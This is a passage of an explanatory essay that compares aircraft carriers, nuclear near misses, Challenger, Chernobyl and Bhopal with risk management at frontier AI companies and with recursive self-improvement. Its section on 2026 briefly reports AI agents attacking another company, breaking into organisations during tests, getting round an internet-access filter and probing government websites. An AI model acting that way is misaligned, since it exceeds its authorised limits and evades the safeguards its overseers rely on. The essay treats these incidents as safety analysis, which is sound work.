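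Rehearsal matters just as much. After a refit, a crew spends many weeks landing single aircraft before it moves on to busier schedules. To save money, the Navy cut this period by two weeks for one ship, and the crew had to finish training during a difficult ocean exercise. Rochlin and his colleagues thought the danger to people and equipment was visibly higher. They also came to believe that constant crew turnover helped, because newcomers questioned routines and experienced crew members had to defend them, which kept both groups from growing complacent.

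In 1999 the psychologist Karl Weick and two colleagues reviewed such studies and listed five habits of high-reliability organisations. The first is "preoccupation with failure". Staff treat a small error as a sign that something is wrong in the system, and they report it promptly so that others can look for the cause. Another is deference to expertise, which means that in a crisis the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

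### When these habits work

La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing" and work with fairly stable technology. Leveson and colleagues reply that few dangerous industries meet these conditions. They add that where people do have nearly complete knowledge, ordinary safety engineering can already deal with most of the risk.

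A carrier's crew changes constantly, but in about 75 years the technology had gone through only a few major changes, the greatest of which was the arrival of jets. Even so, adapting was hard. Rochlin and colleagues describe how crews had to relearn launching, landing and parking aircraft at sea, with no books to learn from. They call the US Navy's written guidelines "the book of historical errors", and they expected the Soviet Navy, then fitting out its first large carrier, to lose lives while it learned. The US Navy could learn by trial and error because no single accident on deck threatened the whole organisation, let alone anyone ashore. AI companies have far less time to learn about each model before they replace it, and, as Robinson argued, trial and error fails once the errors become dangerous.

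The authority to halt operations transfers more easily to AI companies. Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor on deck can only make decisions that favour safety. There is little other traffic at sea, so an aborted landing rarely creates a new danger. At a busy airport, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Stopping a training run is much like aborting a landing at sea, because the company can usually restart from a saved copy and lose only time. Switching off a model that hospitals or banks already depend on could create new dangers, as an aborted landing can at a busy airport.

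Goals are a bigger obstacle. In peacetime, a carrier's crew loses little by cancelling flying in bad weather, because the purpose of the exercise is to get everyone back on deck. But companies have products to sell, and agencies have deadlines to meet. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, NASA's managers were telling shuttle employees that safety came first, but the agency also gave them a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. An AI company racing to release a model is more like NASA in this respect than like a peacetime carrier.

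Another problem with the research is that the Berkeley group chose organisations that were already safe, so they could not tell which habits had made them safe. Looking back on the work in the opening chapter of *Organizing for Reliability*, Roberts includes a story about an officer inspecting a gun drill. Nobody could explain one soldier's part in it until a veteran of the First World War recognised that the job had been to hold the horses. High-reliability organisations probably have useless routines of this kind too. The chapter also acknowledges that the group studied units such as the flight deck, which do not necessarily represent the whole ship, let alone the whole Navy.

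### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the American military's handling of nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). High-reliability theory should hold there if it holds anywhere, because the staff were disciplined and highly trained, and everyone knew the stakes. No American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. But Sagan obtained classified records under the Freedom of Information Act and, according to a 1993 report in the Roanoke Times, found more close calls than even some senior officers had known about. He described "bizarre and dangerous interactions" and safety violations, but did not think any incident had taken the country to the brink of nuclear disaster.

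One false alarm came on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when American forces were on high alert over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, that a missile was flying from Cuba towards Florida. A second look at the data seemed to confirm it. Before anyone responded, the expected time of impact passed with no explosion (Wright, 2015, *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis*).

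Someone at the radar station was checking the software and displays with a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon exactly where a missile from Cuba would have appeared. Two safeguards should have prevented the confusion. An office was supposed to warn the operators about passing satellites, but its staff were busy with other work because of the crisis. Other radars were supposed to check Moorestown's readings, but they were not operating.

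The false alarm fits Perrow's theory well. A routine equipment check combined with a harmless satellite in a way nobody had planned for, and the crisis that made a false alarm so dangerous also weakened one of the safeguards against it. The alarm did no harm because the officers had a few minutes to wait and see. An automatic system for responding to an attack would have removed those minutes.

Another incident shows how poor communication could be. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2010), Sagan describes how Vandenberg Air Force Base in California went ahead with a scheduled missile test during the crisis, although crews had been putting nuclear warheads on the surrounding missiles. Wright adds that President Kennedy did not know about the launch, and that Soviet observers could have mistaken it for the start of an attack.

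Sagan concluded that luck and the good sense of individuals had prevented disaster more often than the system had. A defender of high-reliability theory can reply that the theory itself recommends leaving room for individual good sense. Leveson and colleagues say that readers can take the same near misses as proof of luck or of robust defences. They think the evidence cannot settle the dispute as the two sides have stated it.

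The two theories are hard to test, partly because of how they are defined. Roberts proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. An organisation that has a catastrophe therefore stops being an example, and its failure does not count against the theory. Perrow never said how long a dangerous system should last before its first accident, so a clean record cannot refute his theory. Narrower claims are easier to test. For instance, researchers could compare similar ships with longer and shorter periods of rehearsal. The carrier that lost two weeks of training is weak evidence that rehearsal reduces risk.

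### Challenger

NASA had many of the recommended safeguards, including expert engineers, formal reviews and backup parts, when it launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the accident to what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from safety rules because nothing has yet gone wrong.

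Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets to keep the hot gas inside. On earlier flights, engineers had found that gas was eroding the rings, which the design did not allow for. They documented the damage, and the shuttle kept returning safely. According to Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, NASA and its contractors took each safe flight as further evidence that the seals were safe. They were also reassured by the second ring in each joint, but the two rings were not independent, because the failure of the first led to the failure of the second.

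On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, argued against the launch in a teleconference with NASA. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that cold rubber would not seal the joints. They wanted to wait until the rings were at least 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier launch. NASA's managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break from the call, during which they overruled their engineers.

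NASA's rules had originally required engineers to show that a flight was safe. After several delays, the objectors that night had to show that it was unsafe. They could not, because nobody had flown in such cold. The lack of data was a good reason to wait, but it was counted against them instead.

Vaughan argued that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, because over years of reviews they had learned to see the erosion as acceptable. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. If she is right, punishing the people who made the decision would not have prevented similar decisions later.

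*Challenger* was not a normal accident by Perrow's definition, because a part that engineers were already worried about failed in roughly the way they feared. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that people often mistake disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and *Challenger* for freak events that nobody could have foreseen, when somebody usually knew about the danger and organisations failed to act. This supports Hopkins's view of Three Mile Island, though Perrow's reply that the important warnings are hard to pick out in advance applies here too.

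### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to frontier AI companies. They compare *Challenger* with Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice after Boeing had done much of the certification work itself. They find that four mechanisms in these accidents are also at work in AI development.

AI companies face production pressure. They compete with one another, governments worry about China, and anyone who wants to delay a release has to persuade people who want to go faster. Past success also gives companies false assurance. When a model passes its tests and does no great harm after release, the company treats the next one as probably safe too. This resembles the reasoning about the shuttle's O-rings, but has weaker support, because the shuttle stayed much the same from one flight to the next, while a new model may have abilities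 its predecessor lacked.

The third mechanism is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way an ordinary division of labour stops information from reaching the people who need it, even when nobody conceals anything. Safety researchers, product teams and executives work in different groups with different incentives, so a worrying test result may never affect the decision to release. As evidence, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that products were taking priority over safety. The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have complied.

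"Erosion" is an odd word for this last problem, since AI companies never had a strong regulator to lose. The parallel with NASA is weakest here, because NASA's engineers departed from a written standard for the O-rings, whereas AI companies have few mature standards to depart from. Barkett and colleagues answer that this makes things worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard. That may be true, but the lack of standards also makes deviance hard to identify.

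Their choice of cases has the opposite bias to the Berkeley group's. They chose three disasters with unusually full records, and accept that these show how the mechanisms work but not how often those mechanisms end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, from oil to healthcare, and take this as a sign that the problem is general. But if almost every dangerous industry has these dynamics, finding them at an AI company is weak evidence that the company is heading for a disaster.

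Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, whereas it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning. AI companies are also more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage, and employ substantial safety teams. The most important limit is that the complete evidence for normalisation exists only after a disaster. Until then, resignations and rewritten safety policies are as consistent with a company learning under difficult conditions as with one drifting towards failure.

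They suggest a partial way to tell whether a company is learning or normalising deviance. Its policies should change in response to new information about safety if it is learning, but loosen in response to competitors' moves if it is normalising deviance. The method needs a long series of policy revisions, but it is still useful for examining what the companies did in 2026.

### The pauses and pledges of 2026

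In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

This looks like normalisation by the proposed test, because the commitment now depends on competitors. But the managers Vaughan studied did not notice their standard slipping, whereas Anthropic changed its rule deliberately and in public. And pausing alone might only help less careful companies. The greater worry is that new employees will later take the weaker rule for granted, and the next revision will start from there.

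The companies' behaviour in the summer suggests the opposite. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the company halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic did this even though it had dropped the pledge six months earlier.

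These pauses followed new information about safety, as we would expect if the companies were learning, but they are fairly weak evidence of it. NASA also grounded the shuttle after *Challenger*, and a company whose agents have just attacked somebody has legal and commercial reasons to stop. OpenAI's first pause also did not solve the problem. On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run resumed, an agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

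The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had given up a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The company acted on a warning before release, even though it had something to lose from the delay. NASA and Thiokol had the same choice on the night of the teleconference and decided to launch.

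OpenAI also said publicly that it would resume the paused training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to go ahead, as NASA's original rules did. However, OpenAI itself decides when it is confident enough, and Barkett and colleagues want that decision made by people outside the chain of command that is under pressure to release products. If OpenAI restarts after showing what it has fixed, that will support the view that it is learning, but if it restarts because a competitor has released a better model, Vaughan's account will fit much better.

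## Chernobyl: runaway reactions and AI that speeds up AI research

At Three Mile Island, the nuclear reaction stopped eight seconds into the accident, and the heat left in the fuel caused the damage. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the reaction itself grew out of control. An engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button early on 26 April 1986, and within seconds the reactor's power had multiplied. Some writers fear that AI could run away similarly, because AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. The comparison is about speed of growth, so we start with how a chain reaction grows.

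### How a chain reaction grows

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is exactly 1, the power stays level. Above 1, the power grows exponentially. If each generation lasts *l* seconds, the power after *t* seconds is roughly

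P(t) = P(0) × e^((k − 1)t / l)

where P(0) is the starting power and e is about 2.718.

The length of a generation therefore matters as much as k. According to the US Department of Energy's training handbook *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, appear almost instantly when a nucleus splits. About 0.65 per cent in uranium fuel are delayed neutrons, which appear later, when the fragments of the nucleus decay. Nuclear Power Training's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons Summary* gives a generation time of about 0.00005 seconds for prompt neutrons and 12.5 seconds for delayed ones. The average is 0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5, or about 0.081 seconds, almost all of it from the delayed neutrons.

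Suppose k is 1.001, so that each generation is a tenth of a per cent larger than the last:

| | Prompt neutrons only | With delayed neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| Average generation | 0.00005 seconds | 0.081 seconds |
| Time for power to double | 0.035 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Growth in one second | nearly 500 million times | about 1.2 per cent |

The growth in the middle column would destroy any core and is too fast for any operator to react to. With delayed neutrons, the same k gives operators time to notice the rise and push in a control rod, which absorbs neutrons. But once k is more than about 0.65 per cent above 1, the prompt neutrons alone can keep the reaction growing, so the delayed ones no longer slow it down. Engineers call this point prompt criticality.

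A reactor's stability also depends on how k changes as the power rises. In a stable design, extra heat lowers k and the reaction slows. Chernobyl's Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet type that cooled its fuel with boiling water and used graphite to slow the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium. The water absorbed some neutrons, so when it turned to steam, fewer were absorbed and k could rise. More power made more steam, which could raise the power further. Other effects outweighed this one in normal running, but not on the night of the accident.

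### The test

The test was supposed to make the plant safer. If the plant lost its electricity supply, some emergency cooling pumps would have to run on current from a turbine still spinning after its steam had been cut off. A test on Unit 3 in 1982 had shown that the current did not last long enough, and Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without such a test. The fullest account of what followed is in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, by a group that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in the Soviet investigations printed with it.

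The operators began to lower the power soon after 1 a.m. on 25 April. At 2 p.m. they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, as the test plan required. The controller of the Kiev grid then asked them to postpone the test, so they ran the reactor at about half power for another nine hours with that system still disconnected.

At 12:28 a.m. on 26 April, while the operators were switching between automatic control systems, the power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30. Xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was building up in the core and absorbing neutrons. To compensate, the operators pulled out more control rods, and by about 1 a.m. they had brought the power back to 200 megawatts. The plan called for 700, but they went ahead with the test.

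Almost all 211 rods were now near the top. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and a calculation after the accident put the figure at eight. The operators probably did not know it was this low. The computer that worked out the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes, and was unreliable that night. They also thought the minimum was there to help them balance the power across a very large core, and did not know that withdrawing the rods made the steam effect much stronger.

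The operators had all eight main pumps running, instead of the usual six. The water entering the core was only about 3°C below boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam near the bottom. At 12:43 they had also blocked the signal that would have shut down the reactor when both turbines stopped.

At 1:23:04 the operators closed the steam valves to the turbine and the test began. As the turbine slowed, the four pumps it was powering slowed too, and the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 per cent. One of the Soviet investigations found no rise in power during the next half minute. At 1:23:40 an engineer pressed the shutdown button, and the investigators could not establish why.

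A length of graphite hung under the absorbing part of each shutdown rod. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay below the graphite, and the graphite displaced this water as the rod started down. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so the rods at first *increased* the reaction in the lower part of the core. Full insertion took 18 seconds, but calculations suggest that the power rose tens of times over in about five seconds.

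Nine seconds after the engineer pressed the button, an alarm signalled a burst fuel channel. The space around the core could withstand only about two channels bursting at once. If more burst, the steam could lift the 2,000-tonne cover and tear apart all the remaining channels. The intense release of radioactive material ended only on the tenth day, according to GreenFacts.

### The first account and the second

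At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the accident on an extremely improbable series of violations by the operators and did not mention the faulty rods. The advisory group found this explanation plausible and repeated it in its first report, INSAG-1. Western analysts publicly suggested that the rods were faulty after some of them had trouble reproducing the rise in power without the fault. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

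INSAG-7 withdrew several of the charges. No rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The chief engineer had authorised disconnecting the emergency cooling, which the group thought had made no difference to the accident. Procedures required the operators to block the turbine signal at such low power. INSAG-1 had claimed that this signal would have saved the reactor, but the group now thought it might have destroyed the reactor sooner by inserting the same rods.

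The IAEA group now put much more weight on the design, and on a regulator too weak to resist the pressure to produce electricity. It still faulted the operators for breaking the rule on rods, and for changing the test on the spot, instead of stopping to think, when they could not reach the planned power. The group also admitted that nobody knows for certain what started the surge. Anatoly Dyatlov, who had been the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations, disputed even the revised report. In NEI Magazine, he rejected the idea that the high pump flow had brought the incoming water close to boiling.

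### Was Chernobyl a normal accident?

The essay *Normal Accidents and Macro-Systems* calls Chernobyl a normal accident, and a review of Perrow's book in MIT Technology Review (2000) counts it among the disasters that bore out his warnings. In some ways Chernobyl fits his theory better than Three Mile Island does. The xenon, the pumps, the raised rods and the graphite affected one another in ways the operators could not see, and the power then multiplied too fast for anyone to respond. The accident also illustrates Perrow's complaint about safety devices, because it happened during a test of one safety measure and another, the shutdown system, probably did the final damage.

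But a normal accident is one that nobody anticipated, and engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised to change the design, but he never did. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had also pointed to the instability, but Chernobyl's operators had not learned what caused it. Apparently many people who knew about the rods thought the conditions that would make them dangerous would never arise.

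So Chernobyl does not meet Perrow's definition, although it unfolded very much as he described. It was not inevitable either, because the designers had a choice, as Leveson and colleagues argued about coupling in general. After the accident, Soviet engineers weakened the steam effect in these reactors by putting fixed absorbers in the cores and using more enriched fuel. They also made the shutdown system faster.

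### Fermi's pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use reactors to argue that companies should not build superhuman AI with anything like today's understanding. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they describe how Enrico Fermi built the first reactor under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago. On 2 December 1942 he raised k to 1.0006. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold, before he shut the pile down. Raising k another 0.65 per cent would have taken the pile to prompt criticality, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe that margin as the whole difference between a useful reactor and one that explodes.

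They think that a self-amplifying process can be harmless right up to a threshold, so you can learn little about a pile of uranium from working with slightly smaller ones. Fermi was safe because he had worked out the rules beforehand. Inspectors and safety handbooks would not have helped people who did not understand the reaction, and in their view nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. They concede that Fermi could have been wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb test was three times as powerful as expected, because its designers thought that one form of lithium in the bomb was inert. They answer the objection that every such process eventually reaches a limit by saying that the limit may come long after the disaster.

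Chernobyl supports part of this. The operators knew a rule about control rods but not the reason for it, and breaking it seemed harmless until somebody tried to shut the reactor down. But the narrow margin was not enough to cause the accident. Other reactors also depend on delayed neutrons, and they are much safer when k falls as the power rises. To know how dangerous a self-amplifying process is, we need to know both where the threshold is and how the feedback changes as the process speeds up.

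The accident also suggests that preventing a disaster can take bureaucracy as well as understanding. Soviet engineers had known about the fault in the control rods since 1983, more than two years before the explosion, but they needed a regulator that could force the designer to fix it.

The blog essay *Don't Worry – It Can't Happen* draws a more modest parallel between past doubts that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and the claim that AI is too unreliable to improve itself. Those doubts were wrong because engineers can deliberately create conditions that do not occur in nature. The parallel is a fair warning against assuming that the feedback will stay weak, but it doesn't show how strong the feedback is now.

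### The counterpart of k

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues try to estimate that strength. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find still better algorithms.

In their model, the counterpart of k is the percentage by which the pace of new improvements rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed. If it is above 1, progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls, because the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than AI's ability to help find them. In industries from farming to semiconductors,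 the figure has been well below 1.

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- The return on research effort. They put this at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capabilities to better algorithms. Capabilities rise by about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, each time algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e.
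- The response of research effort to more capable AI. They have almost no evidence for this one, so they work out how large it would have to be.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, the threshold is a 15 per cent gain in research productivity for each extra point on the index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was not clear that AI made engineers any faster. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff thought Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

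Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they think it is getting stronger and may cross that threshold soon. They also think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. One of the estimates they list, by Anson Ho, has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in the same formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below Anthropic's 9 per cent. I would not conclude from this that the acceleration has begun, because the comparison combines the highest estimate of one number with a doubtful estimate of another. But the finding that we are below the threshold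 depends on which estimates one trusts.

Anthropic's other figures for 2026, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, show that AI is doing more of the work, but not how much faster research is going. The company's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic was assessing its own product in both cases.

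In these models, even complete automation of AI research would not set off an intelligence explosion if each improvement made the next one hard enough to find. In 1965, by contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off.

### The counterpart of delayed neutrons

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) arrives at a similar threshold differently and also accounts for delay. Its "reproduction number" is the research gain that each improvement passes on to later systems, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. But an improvement speeds up research only after developers have built it into a new model and put that model to work, much as a delayed neutron is released only after a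 fission fragment decays.

This delay limits the speed of a runaway. However fast the research becomes, the extra progress cannot grow faster than ln(R)/τ, where R is the reproduction number and τ is the length of the cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the extra progress takes at least ten months to double. If AI cut the cycle to one month, it could double in less than two months. Reactor operators cannot change how long delayed neutrons take to appear, but AI companies are trying to shorten their development cycles.

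Burtsev also shows that fast progress is poor evidence of a runaway, because more money and chips can produce it while the reproduction number, R, is below 1. R can also pass 1 some time before anyone notices an acceleration. Companies can pass 1 together when none of them has done so alone. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's, their combined R is 1.1. All of this is theory, and his numerical scenarios are illustrations that don't rest on measurements.

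### Where the comparison breaks

Fermi could predict what his pile would do because physicists had measured how neutrons behave. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI research, and the formula may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this and cite evidence that better algorithms help large models more than small ones, an effect their simplest calculation ignores.

The thresholds also mean different things. A reactor's chain reaction dies out when k stays below 1, but AI research below its threshold continues for as long as companies add people and chips. A dangerous model could therefore arrive without self-sustaining acceleration. A runaway reaction also does damage directly, whereas faster AI research is dangerous mainly because it leaves less time to build safeguards.

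A chain reaction can run on the fuel already in the core, but AI research needs computing power, data and usually people, and a shortage of any of them can slow it. In 2024, by one estimate, OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research computing on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. If AI produces ideas faster than a company can test them, the company needs more chips to keep up. Some improvements also run out, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, perhaps confined to tasks with easily checked answers, like coding and mathematics. Revenue from better models can buy more chips and ease some of these limits, but data centres take time to build, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

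All this suggests that an AI runaway would take months or years, so people would have far more time to intervene than the engineer at Chernobyl had. They would still have to know it was happening. After the accident, Soviet engineers put the rod figure on a display in the control room. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for similar figures: the growth of their algorithmic efficiency, the split of their research spending between people and computing, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Outsiders cannot reliably estimate these figures, but the companies could publish them now.

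## Bhopal: limiting and containing a hazard in chemical plants

A chemical company can often choose how much poison to keep, whereas a reactor cannot make electricity without a large hazard in its core. On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate (MIC) began to escape from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, and drifted over the surrounding houses while people slept. It was the worst accident in the chemical industry's history, and the plant did not need to store MIC. Chemical engineers and regulators have since argued about how much hazardous material a company may hold and what it must show first. People who want to regulate AI now ask similar questions about models.

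### The release

The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, which the American company Union Carbide controlled. The plant used MIC to make the insecticide carbaryl. Demand had fallen and the plant was running at barely half its capacity, so unused MIC had built up. Company rules limited each storage tank to half full, or about 30 tons, but tank E610 held 42 tons.

In late October the tank lost most of the nitrogen pressure that workers used to push the MIC out, so they could not empty it. They tried to restore the pressure on 1 December and failed. The following night, water got into the tank. Water reacts with MIC and gives off heat, and iron from corroding pipes helped speed up the reaction. As at Chernobyl, the process reinforced itself, because the liquid reacted faster as the tank got hotter. The usual explanation for the water is that it ran in through connected pipework while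 workers were washing out a blocked pipe. Union Carbide argued instead that an employee had deliberately attached a hose.

This runaway was much slower than Chernobyl's. The pressure in the tank rose from 2 to 10 pounds per square inch between 10:30 and 11 p.m., but two senior employees thought the gauge was faulty. By 11:30 workers could feel the gas, and 15 minutes later they found a leak, which they decided to deal with after a tea break. At 12:40 a.m. the reaction suddenly accelerated and the relief valve burst open. About 30 tonnes of MIC escaped within an hour, and the total reached about 40 tonnes.

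The plant had several protections against such a release:

| Protection | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC cold, so that any reaction would be slow | Shut down since January 1982, with no coolant since June 1984 |
| Temperature alarm | Warn staff if the tank rose above 11°C | Disconnected, since the uncooled tanks were always warmer than that |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby, with too little caustic soda for so large a leak |
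| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Out of use while a corroded pipe awaited repair, and too small in any case |
| Public siren | Warn the city | Sounded briefly at 12:50 a.m., then silent until after the leak had stopped |

A plant that is short of business has the same reason to neglect every one of these protections, which makes losing all of them on one night far more likely than if they failed independently. The flare and scrubber were also too small for this release, so better maintenance alone would not have contained it.

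When the police telephoned, people at the plant twice told them that everything was fine. Staff at the city's main hospital first heard that the gas was ammonia, then phosgene, and finally "MIC", an abbreviation they did not know.

Nobody knows how many people died. The official count of immediate deaths was 2,259, and the state government later confirmed 3,787. Other estimates put deaths from gas-related disease at 8,000 or more, and some claims exceed 16,000. The figures differ partly because some cover only the first days, while others include deaths years later from illnesses that the gas may have caused. Many of the victims lived in a shanty town by the plant, and mass burials and cremations began before anyone could count the bodies properly. A 2006 government affidavit put injuries at 558,125, about 3,900 of them severe and permanently disabling.

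### Perrow's verdict

Charles Perrow placed chemical plants among the systems most prone to system accidents. But in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on his theory, he wrote that neither Bhopal nor Chernobyl was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes and the accidents were clearly avoidable. The record at Bhopal supports him. Before the disaster, phosgene killed a worker there in 1981, several leaks injured people in 1982, and a local journalist warned the city that it was living on the edge of a volcano.

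Perrow was puzzled that hundreds of plants could have caused a disaster like Bhopal but only one had. He concluded that it is hard to have a catastrophe, because it takes a large volume of toxic material, a wind in the wrong direction, and people nearby who get no warning and do not know what the gas is. The US government later counted 17 American releases in 20 years with the same potential as Bhopal, but the other conditions had been missing. Few people were at work when a vapour cloud destroyed the Flixborough chemical plant in England in 1974, because it was a Saturday.

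If Perrow is right, an industry can go for decades without a catastrophe and still be handling its hazards badly. Inspectors can also misjudge how safe a plant is. American safety officials declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it had a similar leak, then called it an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. Likewise, when an escaped AI agent does little harm, it matters whether the company's safeguards limited the damage or the agent happened to reach nothing important.

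### Inherent safety

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, thought that most reports on Bhopal concentrated on why the scrubber and the flare had failed, when they should have asked why the tank was there. In Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009), he explains that MIC was an intermediate, not a raw material or the product. The plant could have used it as fast as it made it, and the worst leak would then have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. He had drawn this lesson, which he summed up as "What you don't have can't leak," from Flixborough, where an explosion of leaking hydrocarbon killed 28 people. That leak was so large because only 6 per cent of the hydrocarbon reacted on each pass through the plant, and the rest had to go round again.

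Inherent safety means removing or shrinking a hazard instead of adding devices to control it. Kletz and his followers recommend four main methods:

- Keep less of the dangerous material, as the plant at Bhopal could have done.
- Substitute a safer material or process. Other companies made carbaryl without MIC by combining the same ingredients in a different order, though it cost more.
- Use milder conditions, such as lower temperatures and pressures. A liquefied gas escapes far more slowly from a cold tank at normal pressure than from a warm one under high pressure.
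- Simplify the plant, so that it has fewer valves to set wrongly and fewer pipes that connect things by accident.

A plant that keeps no stock of MIC does not need a working scrubber to prevent another Bhopal. Perrow complained that safety devices add complexity, but this method mostly removes equipment. According to Kletz, many companies cut or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates within a year of the disaster.

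This approach has limits. The alternative route to carbaryl still started from phosgene, the gas that had killed the worker in 1981. Sometimes the product itself is the hazard. In 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot in England, and exploded. A depot has to store fuel, so it cannot follow Kletz's advice by storing none. For such sites, he advises keeping other people's buildings away.

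### Threshold quantities

A regulator cannot examine every site that holds a drum of solvent, so Europe's Seveso directive covers only sites that hold at least a threshold quantity of a dangerous substance. It is named after a town in northern Italy where a chemical plant released a cloud containing dioxin in 1976. The first version dates from 1982. European governments tightened it after Bhopal and have replaced it twice, most recently in 2012.

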